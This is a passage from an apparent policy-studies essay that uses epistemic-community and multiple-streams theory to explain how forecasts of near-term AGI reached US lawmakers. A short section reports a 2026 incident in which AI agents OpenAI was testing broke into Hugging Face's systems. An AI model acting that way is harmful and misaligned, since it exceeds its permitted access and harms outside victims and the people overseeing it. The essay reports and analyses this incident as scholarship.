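The closest precedent comes from the Cold War. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied the American specialists who developed the theory of nuclear arms control. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders' expectations about such a war and how to control it came from causal theories and abstract models. The US government chose the specialists' ideas as the basis for negotiations, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments wrote them into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles. Because limiting defences leaves a country's own cities exposed, the treaty made sense mainly to people who accepted the theory that mutual exposure discourages a first strike.

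Like the arms controllers Adler studied, AGI forecasters reason about something that has never happened, and officials can't check their conclusions against experience. Adler also found that the arms controllers were several factions with common ground against shared rivals, so a community can apparently disagree a good deal and still succeed.

However, the government selected one set of ideas from those on offer and, as a later review of the theory notes, had also picked the group's original members. If officials choose their experts, the experts' knowledge may explain the content of a policy but not why officials listened to them. The treaty is much stronger evidence of influence than anything in the AGI record. A government that rejected the arms controllers' theory would have had less reason to sign the treaty, whereas lawmakers could vote for the Pentagon's steering committee without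 believing in short timelines.

### When experts persuade

The later review, *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013), lists conditions that help experts persuade officials, drawn from several 1990s studies that the political scientist Anthony Zito had summarised. Experts are more persuasive when an issue is uncertain and politically prominent, or when officials are unhappy with past policies. They need access to decision-makers and some ability to anticipate what other players will want. They do better early in a debate, while its terms are still open, and on technical questions rather than broad political ones. High professional standing and less united rivals also help. Persuasion is easier when trustworthy numbers are available, when the subject is a natural system instead of a social one, and when the experts' goals fit the norms of the officials' institutions.

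Many of these conditions favoured the forecasters between 2023 and 2025. AI was new and prominent, the terms of the debate were still open, and senior people from the laboratories had little trouble getting a hearing. Whether the final condition, fit with institutional norms, favoured them depended on the policy they proposed. Defence and intelligence agencies exist partly to keep the United States ahead of its rivals, so the claim that AGI is near fits their norms much better when it comes with a call to build it first than with a call to slow down.

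Cross doubts that crises matter as much as Haas suggests. She argues that uncertainty is nearly constant in world politics, and that experts may need to establish themselves before a crisis if they want officials to listen when it comes. Bengio and Russell had been leading computer scientists for decades when senators called them in 2023.

She puts more weight on internal cohesion, and hypothesises that more cohesive communities will have more influence on policy. She suggests judging cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, what professional norms they hold, and how much they share a common culture. A community can be weak on one of these and still be strong overall. In the European Union, for example, when national governments order senior military officials to break an existing consensus, the officials often stay away from the meeting and send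 a deputy to read out the instructions.

The AI safety community, to which many of the best-known forecasters belong, is cohesive. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They found that its recruitment practices also help it to produce and spread its claims. A student might join a reading group, later take a job at an AI company, and keep up with the field through the same forums the whole time.

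Ahmed and colleagues were describing a culture and didn't set out to measure how much it changed any government's views. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on their study to describe close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation, where a relatively small group has an outsized influence on policy. It treats the closeness as a risk, because a community that thinks alike may stop noticing its mistakes. The same closeness can also be a source of strength, which is how Cross would see it.

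Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and that they may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks. This is also a problem in Haas's terms, because he requires *recognised* expertise, and the recognition has to come from outsiders. A senator can infer some expertise from a professor's title but very little from a high reputation on a forum.

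### Who the forecasters are and what they share

Whether the forecasters meet Haas's definition depends on who counts as a forecaster. A broad group would include everyone who told officials that AGI might be close, from Altman and Clark to Saunders and Kokotajlo. A narrower group would include only people in and around AI safety who publish dated forecasts with their reasoning.

The narrower group has fairly clear values. Many of its members draw on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good, and on longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions made now. The broad group has no such shared values. Some members want to build AGI as soon as they can, and others want to stop them.

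The same split appears in their policy aims. People in AI safety disagree about pausing AI development, but most want outside testing and more research on controlling advanced systems. Altman, who also expects AGI soon, has moved away from the licensing agency he once proposed.

Their causal beliefs are harder to identify because specialists don't yet agree on them. Many forecasters think that AI systems able to do AI research would speed up their own improvement, and that this would transform the economy. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes significant disagreement about what the available measurements of research ability imply, with some people sceptical of any dramatic effect. To find out where the disagreements lay, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey that asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with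 unusually good forecasting records, about hypothetical test results.

The criterion the forecasters meet best is shared tests of validity. Haas suggests checking whether members' models contain the same key variables and equations. *AI 2027* and Samuel Hammond's House testimony both relied on METR's measurements of the length of task that AI systems can complete, known as their "time horizon". Forecasters also expect each other to state explicit probabilities and revise them when new evidence arrives. Haas requires only that a community define its own tests, and he doubts that outsiders can usually apply them.

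So the narrower group comes close to being an epistemic community, with some doubt about its causal beliefs, while the broad group doesn't qualify because its members don't share values or policy goals. But much of the access to policymakers belonged to people in the broad group who ran or had worked at AI companies. Haas mentions corporate atmospheric scientists who stood by their findings about ozone even though these conflicted with their employer's immediate economic needs, which is good evidence that they believed what they said. A laboratory executive who says AGI is near can't offer the same evidence, because the forecast helps the company raise money.

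### How much agreement there is

Haas's hardest requirement is an agreed knowledge base. Surveys of wider expert opinion show nothing like agreement that AGI is a few years away.

The largest continuing survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. It attributes about half of the variation in the experts' answers to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. The panel therefore has a wide spread of opinion, with the people who hold short timelines at one end, rather than a rival consensus that AGI is far off.

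In the panel's eighth round, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported in June 2026, the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. An even chance by 2050 on that assumption works out at roughly a 40% chance overall, so the date by which AGI is more likely than not would be later than 2050. (The sum is only approximate, since the two medians may come from different people.)

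The definition was demanding, too. AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

The panel is not impartial either, because its members were predicting whether most of them would one day agree that AGI exists, so the forecast was partly about themselves. Questions of this kind are easy to misread. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after an error over a question framed as a prediction of other people's answers. More seriously, the institute has since concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

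*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 poll of AI researchers with the median of 2047, raises the question of what expertise is relevant. It warns that the participants know about AI but have no particular skill at forecasting, and that experts have often forecast poorly in their own subjects. It also cites a test on another question, the size of existential risk from AI, in which college graduates' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. Even so, it describes AI researchers as among the people best placed to make an informed guess. Forecasters who have never trained a model and researchers who have never kept a record of predictions can therefore each reasonably question the other's expertise.

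In March 2025, two weeks after the New York Times published Ezra Klein's interview with Buchanan, Tech Policy Press ran Eryk Salvaggio's article *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, which asks why policymakers act otherwise (Salvaggio, 2025). If he is right about the researchers, officials weren't deferring to the discipline as a whole. However, a researcher who doesn't believe that AGI is imminent may still give it a real chance of arriving soon.

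Some recognised experts reject the forecast. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, Marcus calls the hypothesis that AGI is imminent "almost certainly wrong", but thinks it absurd to deny that the hypothesis is getting attention in high places. He thinks the scenario most neglected in policy discussions is that AGI does not arrive soon.

The forecasters can reply that Haas never required a whole discipline to agree. He says that economists as a profession are not an epistemic community, but that Keynesians might be one. Cross goes further and says that no whole profession can be an epistemic community, and that rival communities may come from the same profession. Surveys of AI researchers therefore don't disqualify the forecasters any more than a poll of economists in 1935 would have disqualified the Keynesians.

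This reply preserves the definition but weakens the explanation somewhat. A group that speaks for its field has an authority that a faction within it lacks, and Cross expects persuasion to be harder when rival communities present conflicting evidence. Haas himself observes that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts are divided, politics tends to settle the issue more than technical merit does. Dunlop recounts that South African officials dealing with AIDS could choose between an epistemic community and a "counter-epistemic community" with fundamentally different accounts of the disease. When experts are as divided as they are over AGI, Haas's theory doesn't explain why an official sides with one group rather than another.

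### Whether they would withdraw

Haas also proposes a test: if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would not. Dunlop quotes a milder version from 1990, in which they would "retract their advice or suspend judgement". Haas expects members to argue over new information, often intensely, and reach a revised consensus, and he does not require them to withdraw at every surprise.

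The *AI 2027* group is the best case for applying this, because it revises its forecasts in public. After publishing the scenario in April 2025, the group moved its dates later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved them earlier in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. By August, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the dates were slightly earlier still, and the group was somewhat more confident in them because its model and evidence had improved.

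The model behind these updates first predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The forecasters use METR's time-horizon measurements to estimate how much effective computing power such an AI would need. If the time horizon grows faster than expected, the predicted date tends to move earlier, and if growth slows, it moves later. Outsiders can check the whole procedure, unlike an executive's hunch.

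The strongest evidence of the group's good faith is that it moved its forecast to later dates. This made the title of its best-known work look premature and gave critics an easy line of attack, and a lobby that needed the 2027 date would have kept quiet. The group's subsequent move back to earlier dates is weaker evidence because it brought the forecast closer to the message that had made the group famous, although METR's data gave a reason for the change.

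Haas's test is whether a group stops giving policy advice when evidence undermines its central causal belief. This group's central belief is that automating AI research will greatly speed up AI progress. Neither revised date undermined that belief, so the group had no reason to withdraw and went on giving policy advice. The August update was late partly because members had been finishing a plan called *AI 2040: Plan A* and a post on domestic regulation. A harder test would arise if AI systems took over nearly all the programming at a leading company and research there barely accelerated. The group would fail that test if it kept recommending the same policies for the same reasons. So far it has passed an easier one, by behaving as Haas says a community does when the evidence changes but its main belief survives.

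Haas gives a reason to doubt that many communities would pass the hard version. He writes that their informal ties give members moral support for beliefs that others find strange, but also inhibit them from recanting. A close-knit community may thus be more influential, as Cross supposes, and less likely to admit that it was wrong.

### A forecast without its policy

Haydn Belfield applied the theory to AI well before short timelines reached Congress. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) covers 2013 to 2019 and a wide community of researchers, engineers and campaigners. Belfield worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he was describing his own side. The community had put a ban on autonomous weapons on the international agenda, though it hadn't won one. At Google, 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and the company announced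 that it would not renew the contract.

Belfield judged that most of Cross's conditions favoured the community. He expected its window of influence to shrink as AI became less novel and more political, but not to close, because new capabilities would keep raising new problems for policy. ChatGPT did this within three years. Belfield also offered a second explanation for the community's successes: AI specialists were scarce and their employers needed to keep them. Google may have given up Maven because it feared resignations, whether or not the arguments persuaded it. Few officials in Washington had to worry about such resignations. If Google acted largely because of its employees' bargaining power, its decision is weaker evidence of how experts persuade governments.

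The Washington record for 2023 fits Haas's sequence reasonably well. The shock of ChatGPT came first, and then senators called in recognised specialists to explain the dangers. President Biden's executive order that autumn addressed several of the dangers they had described. Short timelines for AGI fit less well, because they became prominent in the Senate only in September 2024, almost two years after the shock.

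Haas's last step, in which experts take up posts and build their views into the institutions they join, has barely begun for AGI. Ben Buchanan, an academic who became a White House adviser, comes close to this, but he has left the post. Senior officials lead both the Pentagon's steering committee and President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and their authority comes from their office rather than from expertise in AI.

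In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, Kalish (2025) argues that great-power competition sidelined the AI safety community. In Kalish's view, the community had many of the attributes Haas lists but failed to gain lasting influence in either country. In the United States, the Biden administration's early openness to safety regulation gave way to political fragmentation and pressure to deregulate. The Chinese government supported AI ethics principles and gave experts a role in its institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

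Kalish was explaining the fate of safety policy and his period ends in 2024, so he doesn't account for why short forecasts became more common in Congress in 2025 while support for the community's policies weakened. Haas would not have expected this, because he argues that ideas enter government together with the causal beliefs, values and political vision of the people who carry them. In Washington, the forecast spread without the rest. *AI 2027* was largely a warning about losing control of AI, yet Vice President Vance, who had read it, voiced a worry about falling behind China.

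## Multiple streams: why an idea is taken up at one moment and not another

Short timelines spread through Washington without the policies most of the forecasters wanted, which is odd on Haas's theory but normal on John Kingdon's. In a 1984 book on how the US government sets its agenda, Kingdon argued that people work out proposals more or less independently of the problems of the day, and then look for a problem to attach them to. Policy changes when someone brings together a problem, a proposal and favourable politics at the right time. A mediocre idea can therefore succeed because it was ready, while a good one waits for years.

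Kingdon drew on an older "garbage can" model, in which organisations make choices in a somewhat disorderly way. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, list six assumptions that came with it. Officials are short of time, often don't know what they want until late in the process, and only partly understand how it works. Participants come and go. Problems, proposals and politics move in separate streams. Officials also face ambiguity, meaning that people can reasonably think about the same situation in several ways.

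*Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) distinguishes ambiguity from uncertainty, because more information reduces uncertainty but not ambiguity. Better measurements of AI systems could narrow the range of plausible dates for AGI, but a senator would still have to decide whether to think of AGI as a matter of jobs, weapons or competition with China.

### How a condition becomes a problem

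Many bad conditions never become problems in Kingdon's sense, because nobody in government thinks the government should do anything about them. Officials notice a condition when an indicator such as the unemployment rate gets worse, when a focusing event such as an accident draws attention to it, or when feedback shows that an existing programme isn't working. Someone still has to persuade policymakers that the condition is a public problem, and scholars call this person a problem broker. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *From policy theory to application*, also count personal experiences and symbols as focusing events. One example is Knut, a polar bear at Berlin Zoo whom campaigners used as a symbol of global warming.

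AGI forecasts don't obviously fit any of these categories, because AGI hasn't happened. A forecaster who wants officials' attention needs something in the present to point to. *How to set the agenda for hepatitis C* quotes Kingdon's observation that people pressing for change work hard at constructing an indicator and "getting others to agree to its worth". The time horizon that METR published in March 2025 became an indicator of this kind.

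An indicator can also keep attention on a problem after a focusing event. *Towards understanding the drivers of policy change*, a study of tuberculosis policy in South Africa, cites Kingdon's point that focusing events have only brief effects unless firmer evidence of a problem accompanies them.

### What survives, and when a window opens

Specialists, who may be civil servants, academics, consultants or lobbyists, develop proposals by discussing and recombining ideas over a long period, a process Kingdon calls softening up. A proposal is more likely to survive if it is technically feasible, its cost is tolerable, it fits the specialists' values and it could plausibly win a majority.

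The political stream consists of the government and legislature, interest groups, and what officials take to be the national mood. A policy window can open when the mood swings, the government changes or a problem worsens. In this account, interest groups do not open windows, because they mostly try to block or change proposals already on the agenda. But *Interest groups in multiple streams* argues that they can also be crucial in shaping problems and proposals, which certainly applies to AI companies.

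Windows close when attention moves on. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), many windows open, but most close before anyone uses them, so people may need to prepare solutions before anyone is looking for them. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a post by the AI safety advocate gabsherm, gives an example from the 2008 financial crisis. The Treasury had drafted a three-page proposal months before the collapse, and Congress largely based the terms of its bank rescue on it. The post uses short timelines as a reason for advocates to prepare early too, since few windows may remain if dangerous systems are only years away.

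Coupling means bringing the streams together. In "consequential" coupling, a problem comes first and someone attaches a proposal to it. In "doctrinal" coupling, someone with a favourite proposal takes advantage of a political opportunity, such as a new government, and finds a problem to justify the proposal. In both cases, a policy entrepreneur promotes the proposal, and an elected leader has to try to assemble a majority for it.

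Kingdon's metaphors left a lot of room for interpretation, so later scholars turned them into hypotheses. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer state the main hypothesis in *Methods and Best Practices in Multiple Streams Applications*, which is that agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready for coupling, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change.

| Subject | Hypothesis | Evidence a researcher needs |
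|---|---|---|
| Problem window | A problem is likelier to open a window if officials think it threatens their re-election | Speeches, interviews or memoirs that show this fear |
| Proposals | Those that meet the survival criteria do better | At least one worked-out proposal that meets them |
| Politics | Proposals that fit the ideology of those in power have an easier time | An elected leader working to pass the proposal |
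| Political window | Elections, new ministers or a shift in mood can open one | A dated change in government or opinion |
| Entrepreneurs | Persistence, connections, access and negotiating skill help | A record of meetings, drafts and testimony |

### Federal AI policy before ChatGPT

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, used the framework to study 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had collected as its key texts on AI strategy. He coded about 2,300 pages, paragraph by paragraph, for the problems, solutions, events and indicators they mentioned. He asked whether officials saw AI mainly as a source of growth and national strength, as in traditional innovation policy, or gave equal weight to its social and ethical effects.

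The traditional view accounted for nearly 96% of the focusing events and 84% of the indicators. The documents hardly mentioned well-known facial recognition scandals, self-driving car crashes, or the warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The most common "problem" was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits. Although 57 of the documents discussed ethics, innovation was the main theme in 40, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four.

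Schiff had no category for timelines, so his figures can't show how often officials mentioned AGI. He also coded the documents alone, and most of them came from the executive branch, which leaves out Congress. But his figures suggest that warnings from famous people had little effect on federal strategy while no striking event supported them.

His explanations for the neglect of ethics apply quite well to AGI. Officials were more open to concerns that engineers could address with a technical standard than to proposals for sweeping social change. Agencies also interpreted AI through their existing duties, none of which included AGI. The road safety agency, for example, could work on the safety of driverless cars but had no reason to take on inequality.

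### Three uses of a date

If officials believe AGI is close and the government isn't ready for it, the forecast itself gives them a problem to solve. The obvious response is to prepare, perhaps with a study or a committee like the one Section 1535 created at the Pentagon.

More often, the date acts as a deadline for a problem that officials already recognise. In July 2023, senators had reason to worry about AI and biological weapons whether the danger was two years away or twenty. When Amodei told them it might be two or three, he gave them a reason to deal with it before other problems. This helps an advocate because many problems compete for officials' attention, and officials usually postpone those that can wait.

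People can also use a predicted date for AGI to argue for a proposal they already support, like the imaginary under secretary who had long wanted tighter chip controls. The Biden administration imposed strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so anyone who later cited AGI to defend the controls was adding another reason for an existing policy. Kingdon's theory implies that this should be common, because in his account solutions often come before the problems they are supposed to solve.

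If forecasters moved their predicted date for AGI to 2060, an official who had treated its arrival as the problem would probably lose interest. One who had used the date as a deadline would still see a problem but could put off dealing with it. An official who had used the date as an argument would look for another one.

### The window after ChatGPT

Whether ChatGPT counts as a focusing event depends on the definition. Schiff cites one that describes focusing events as sudden, uncommon, typically harmful and restricted to a particular place. ChatGPT's release was sudden, but it did no obvious harm, and people could use ChatGPT almost anywhere. ChatGPT fits the broader definition better, because it gave officials both a personal experience and a symbol of AI.

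In *Why and How Is the Power of Big Tech Increasing in the Policy Process?*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) treat the launch of ChatGPT and the popularity of generative AI as a focusing event that increased the power of large technology companies. They argue that these companies influence every stream, mainly to serve their own interests.

Events in 2023 support the first half of that argument. OpenAI released the product that caught officials' attention. Its chief executive signed the statement on extinction risk, which helped to define the problem, and proposed a licensing agency to the Senate as a solution. This complicates the assumption that the streams are independent. Herweg and colleagues defend it as a conceptual device, saying that the streams need only flow as if they were independent. That is reasonable, but when one company supplies the event, the warning and the remedy, a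 researcher who separates the streams could miss the most important connection between them.

The problem stream in 2023 therefore contained a striking new product and warnings about weapons, loss of control and extinction. Short AGI timelines were a minor part of it. Bengio's "few years or decades" made human-level AI seem a present concern, and Amodei's shorter forecast set a deadline for a narrower danger.

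The policy stream contained several proposals, some much more practical than others. A six-month pause was simple to describe but hard to verify, potentially costly to the companies, and contrary to the belief, common in both parties, that America should lead in technology. Licensing was more feasible, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley included it in a bipartisan outline for a law in September 2023, but it required a new agency and a majority in Congress. Reporting rules and safety tests cost less, and the president could introduce them under existing powers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had also published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, having started work on it well before ChatGPT was released.

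In the political stream, President Biden was willing to act, and polls showed rising public concern about AI. Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate, so a major law would have needed support from both parties. The companies said they welcomed regulation, at least in principle.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 is a good example of consequential coupling. Officials recognised a problem and attached the proposals that were easiest to carry out. The survival criteria help explain why the order required reports on large training runs but didn't create a licensing agency. They are less useful for explaining why Biden acted in October rather than June.

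The hypothesis about re-election also fits, though loosely. There is little sign that members of Congress thought they would lose their seats over AI, and they passed no major law on it in 2023, though Biden could act without them.

In *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026) suggest another reading of that year. Sometimes an event forces officials to act when nobody has the basic data. They then have too few interpretations and solutions to choose from, rather than too many, as Kingdon assumed. The paper's example is a coastal city where the sea has suddenly risen and nobody knows why, which districts are at risk or whether the water will go down. Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect officials in that position to fall back on rules of thumb, such as the precautionary principle, and to choose among them according to their values, the national culture and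 the situation.

The order relied heavily on reports and guidance, which was sensible given how little the government knew in 2023 about what the newest models could do. The open letter had called for stronger precaution, which the government did not adopt. Officials with the same lack of information could reasonably choose to stop, to find out more or to hurry, so ignorance alone did not determine the response.

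### The window of early 2025

The second window opened in the political stream. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 with Republican majorities in both houses of Congress. His party's platform had promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, and he revoked it that day.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 on the same day. On many tests, R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and DeepSeek let anyone download it. On 27 January, as investors reacted to the news, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

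R1 was a focusing event for competition with China, but people drew different lessons from it. Some thought the export controls had failed because a Chinese company had built an excellent model anyway, while others thought the government should tighten them to make the next one harder to build. A third group concluded that American companies were spending too much. More information about R1 could correct mistakes about its cost or its chips, but it wouldn't settle which lesson mattered most, which is what Kingdon's followers mean by ambiguity.

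Besides repeal, the policy stream already contained export controls, faster permits for data centres and power plants, safety testing, and a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, which the US-China commission had proposed two months earlier. In the political stream, technology executives had moved closer to Trump, and his supporters disliked what they saw as Biden's excessive regulation. Proposals for safety rules had fitted the previous administration's priorities but now had few powerful supporters.

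The dates suggest that the government favoured speed over safety before DeepSeek could have frightened it into doing so. Trump had promised the repeal months before R1 existed, and he signed a new order on 23 January, four days before the fall in the stock market. The new order called for an action plan within 180 days to maintain American dominance in AI. This was doctrinal coupling, because the policy came first and DeepSeek then supplied a better reason for it. DeepSeek may still have influenced the action plan, which came out in July.

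Timelines had even less influence on these first decisions. The January orders gave no date for AGI, and their supporters didn't need one. Klein's interview with Buchanan appeared in March, *AI 2027* in April and Vance's remarks about it in May, all after the administration had chosen its direction. When short timelines became prominent, people used them mainly to set a deadline in the race with China or to argue for policies the administration already favoured.

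The government also weakened some of the bodies that might have connected the forecast to safety policy. gabsherm lists the revoked order, the narrower mission of the AI Safety Institute and the closure of other advisory bodies. Compared with 2023, forecasters had fewer officials to approach if they wanted the government to slow down and more if they wanted it to speed up.

The contrast between the two windows is the best support for Kingdon's account. Officials in 2023 and 2025 could all agree that AI was advancing fast and still reach different policies, because the political stream had changed. That change explains better than Haas's theory how a warning about losing control could help to justify a race. But Kingdon's framework explains what governments did about AI better than it explains when the belief in short timelines arrived. In September 2024, Blumenthal repeated Toner's range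 of one to three years, nearly eleven months after the first window had produced its main result and four months before the second opened. The theory would fit any date if a mention inside a window counted as coupling and a mention outside it, such as the one at Blumenthal's hearing, counted as softening up.

### Can anyone recognise a window in advance?

Cairney and Zahariadis themselves raised a version of this objection. Herweg and colleagues quote them reporting the criticism that the framework serves as a "deus ex machina in ex-post argumentation". When policy changes, a researcher concludes that a window must have been open and then finds something that could have opened it, but nobody looks for a window when policy stays the same.

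Loose use of the framework has made this worse. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or later chapters on the framework, but only 334 were described in their abstracts as applying the framework. An earlier review concluded that researchers used the same terms but did not always define them the same way.

Herweg and colleagues reply that researchers should also study windows that nobody used and attempts at coupling that failed. Zahariadis did this for the privatisation of British Rail, which came in 1993. He examined four political windows and two problem windows between 1974 and 1992, and compared the failed attempts with the successful one. He found that the policy entrepreneurs' position and strategy mattered a great deal. A theory that can explain the failures as well as the success is harder to accuse of hindsight, although researchers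 still have to define what a window is before they count any.

AI policy has its own failures. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and he returned within five days. The episode drew huge attention and raised obvious questions about who controls a leading laboratory, but Congress didn't pass a law on how such companies govern themselves. At the hearing in September 2024, Toner and others had proposals ready and Blumenthal was an influential supporter, but an election was less than two months away and no event had made AGI an urgent problem for most senators. The main hypothesis predicts that change is unlikely under those conditions, and little changed.

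The objection is also weaker for political windows. The inauguration date was fixed, so anyone could have predicted in 2023 that a window might open on 20 January 2025, although it would have been hard to predict which proposals would get through. The objection remains serious for problem windows, such as the one that opened after ChatGPT's release.

Section 1535 is a harder case. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so the steering committee became law that autumn without a crisis or a new government. *How to set the agenda for hepatitis C* counts the renewal of a government programme as an opportunity for change, and the annual defence act is a similar opportunity. Herweg and colleagues also allow for package deals when legislators vote. With these additions, the framework can account for the committee. It is less clear what opened the window under the stricter rule that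 windows open only when a problem or the politics changes.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Fortune, August 2026). Unlike ChatGPT's release, the breach was a focusing event even under the strict definition, because it was sudden, unusual and harmful, and had an identifiable victim.

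This window is also a fairer test than the earlier ones, because the hypotheses were formed before it opened. They imply that any response should draw on proposals already in circulation and acceptable to the people in power. The White House accord of 29 September is consistent with that. It includes an external auditor, and Toner had recommended outside audits to the Senate two years earlier. It is also voluntary, which suits an administration that dislikes regulation. But the accord came two months after the breach, and more evidence from inside the White House is needed to show that the breach led to it.

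Timelines mattered little here because the agents that broke into Hugging Face already existed. A legislator who expects AGI in 2070 has much the same reason to respond as one who expects it in 2028. A breach like this can make officials take AI more seriously without changing their view of when AGI will arrive. The hypothesis about re-election predicts that members of Congress are more likely to legislate if they come out of the November election believing they could lose their seats over the issue. Researchers can record this prediction before they know the outcome.

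## Policy entrepreneurs: the people and organisations that carried the idea

A policy window leads to change only if somebody uses it. Kingdon called the people who do so policy entrepreneurs, and other scholars have since studied them in their own right. They may work inside or outside government, in an elected post, an interest group or a research organisation. Mintrom's *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* quotes Kingdon's definition of them as people willing to invest "time, energy, reputation, and sometimes money" in the hope of a future return. Kingdon's term covers both people who push a particular proposal and people who only want an idea to get more attention, so it could include someone who spends years publicising a forecast of AGI without asking the government to do anything specific.

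The policy entrepreneur's role overlaps with several others. An expert in Haas's sense is heard because of her knowledge, and should withdraw if the evidence contradicts her. A lobbyist argues for whatever the client wants. An official has authority and duties, and may spend a career carrying out policies others chose. An entrepreneur chooses a change and risks something of his own to bring it about. One person can fill several of these roles, so it is more useful to ask what someone was doing at a given moment than what his job title was.

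Mintrom describes five strategies that policy entrepreneurs use: framing a problem to suit their solution, building networks, working with coalitions, demonstrating an idea on a small scale, and then trying to spread it. Most of this is teamwork; in one study he cites, a tight group of outsiders with ideas and legislators who knew the procedures promoted school choice in Minnesota. Thomas Kalil, who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama and called himself a policy entrepreneur, recommended keeping a large "toolbox" of solutions that could fit whatever problem came up.

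Policy entrepreneurs find it hard to demonstrate a forecast of AGI, because nobody can build a small-scale version first. The nearest substitute is a wargame, and the *AI 2027* team ran about 25 while preparing its scenario. Entrepreneurs also have to do much of their work before a policy window opens, because a senator is more likely to act on a forecast in a crisis if he has already heard it from someone he trusts.

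### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people who know about technology and places them in government offices as temporary staff. Its first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a grant-maker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures, another of the couple's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. These figures come from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, which counted fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. Others went to the White House and the defence and commerce departments.

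In October 2023, Politico drew attention to these fellowships. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, summarised Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was then running an inquiry into AI regulation with the help of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each of whom had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

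Blumenthal's "one to three years" of September 2024 can be traced much more clearly to Helen Toner's written testimony than to that fellow. Someone in that job could have suggested her as a witness or explained her text to the senator beforehand. Such work rarely leaves a public trace, so the fellowships' influence is hard to evaluate even when it is easy to suspect.

The fellows' publicly known work concerned risk and China rather than when AGI would arrive. Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied whether those controls could reduce the combined dangers of AI and biology, at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both could have done the same work while believing that AGI was fifty years away, and both received offers to continue in government.

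The closest this route came to producing a legal provision was the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in August 2025. It would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final act. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during that time his office had worked with Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. His office didn't respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The only evidence linking the fellow to the bill is that both came from Banks's office. The bill also didn't depend on a particular date for AGI.

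It is debatable whether Horizon is itself a policy entrepreneur. Mintrom thinks the label is reasonable for an organisation that consistently trains professional staff who promote new policies. Horizon trains staff, but it says it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work. Open Philanthropy fits Kingdon's definition more easily, since it chose a cause and funded it heavily.

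### CSET, RAND and the White House

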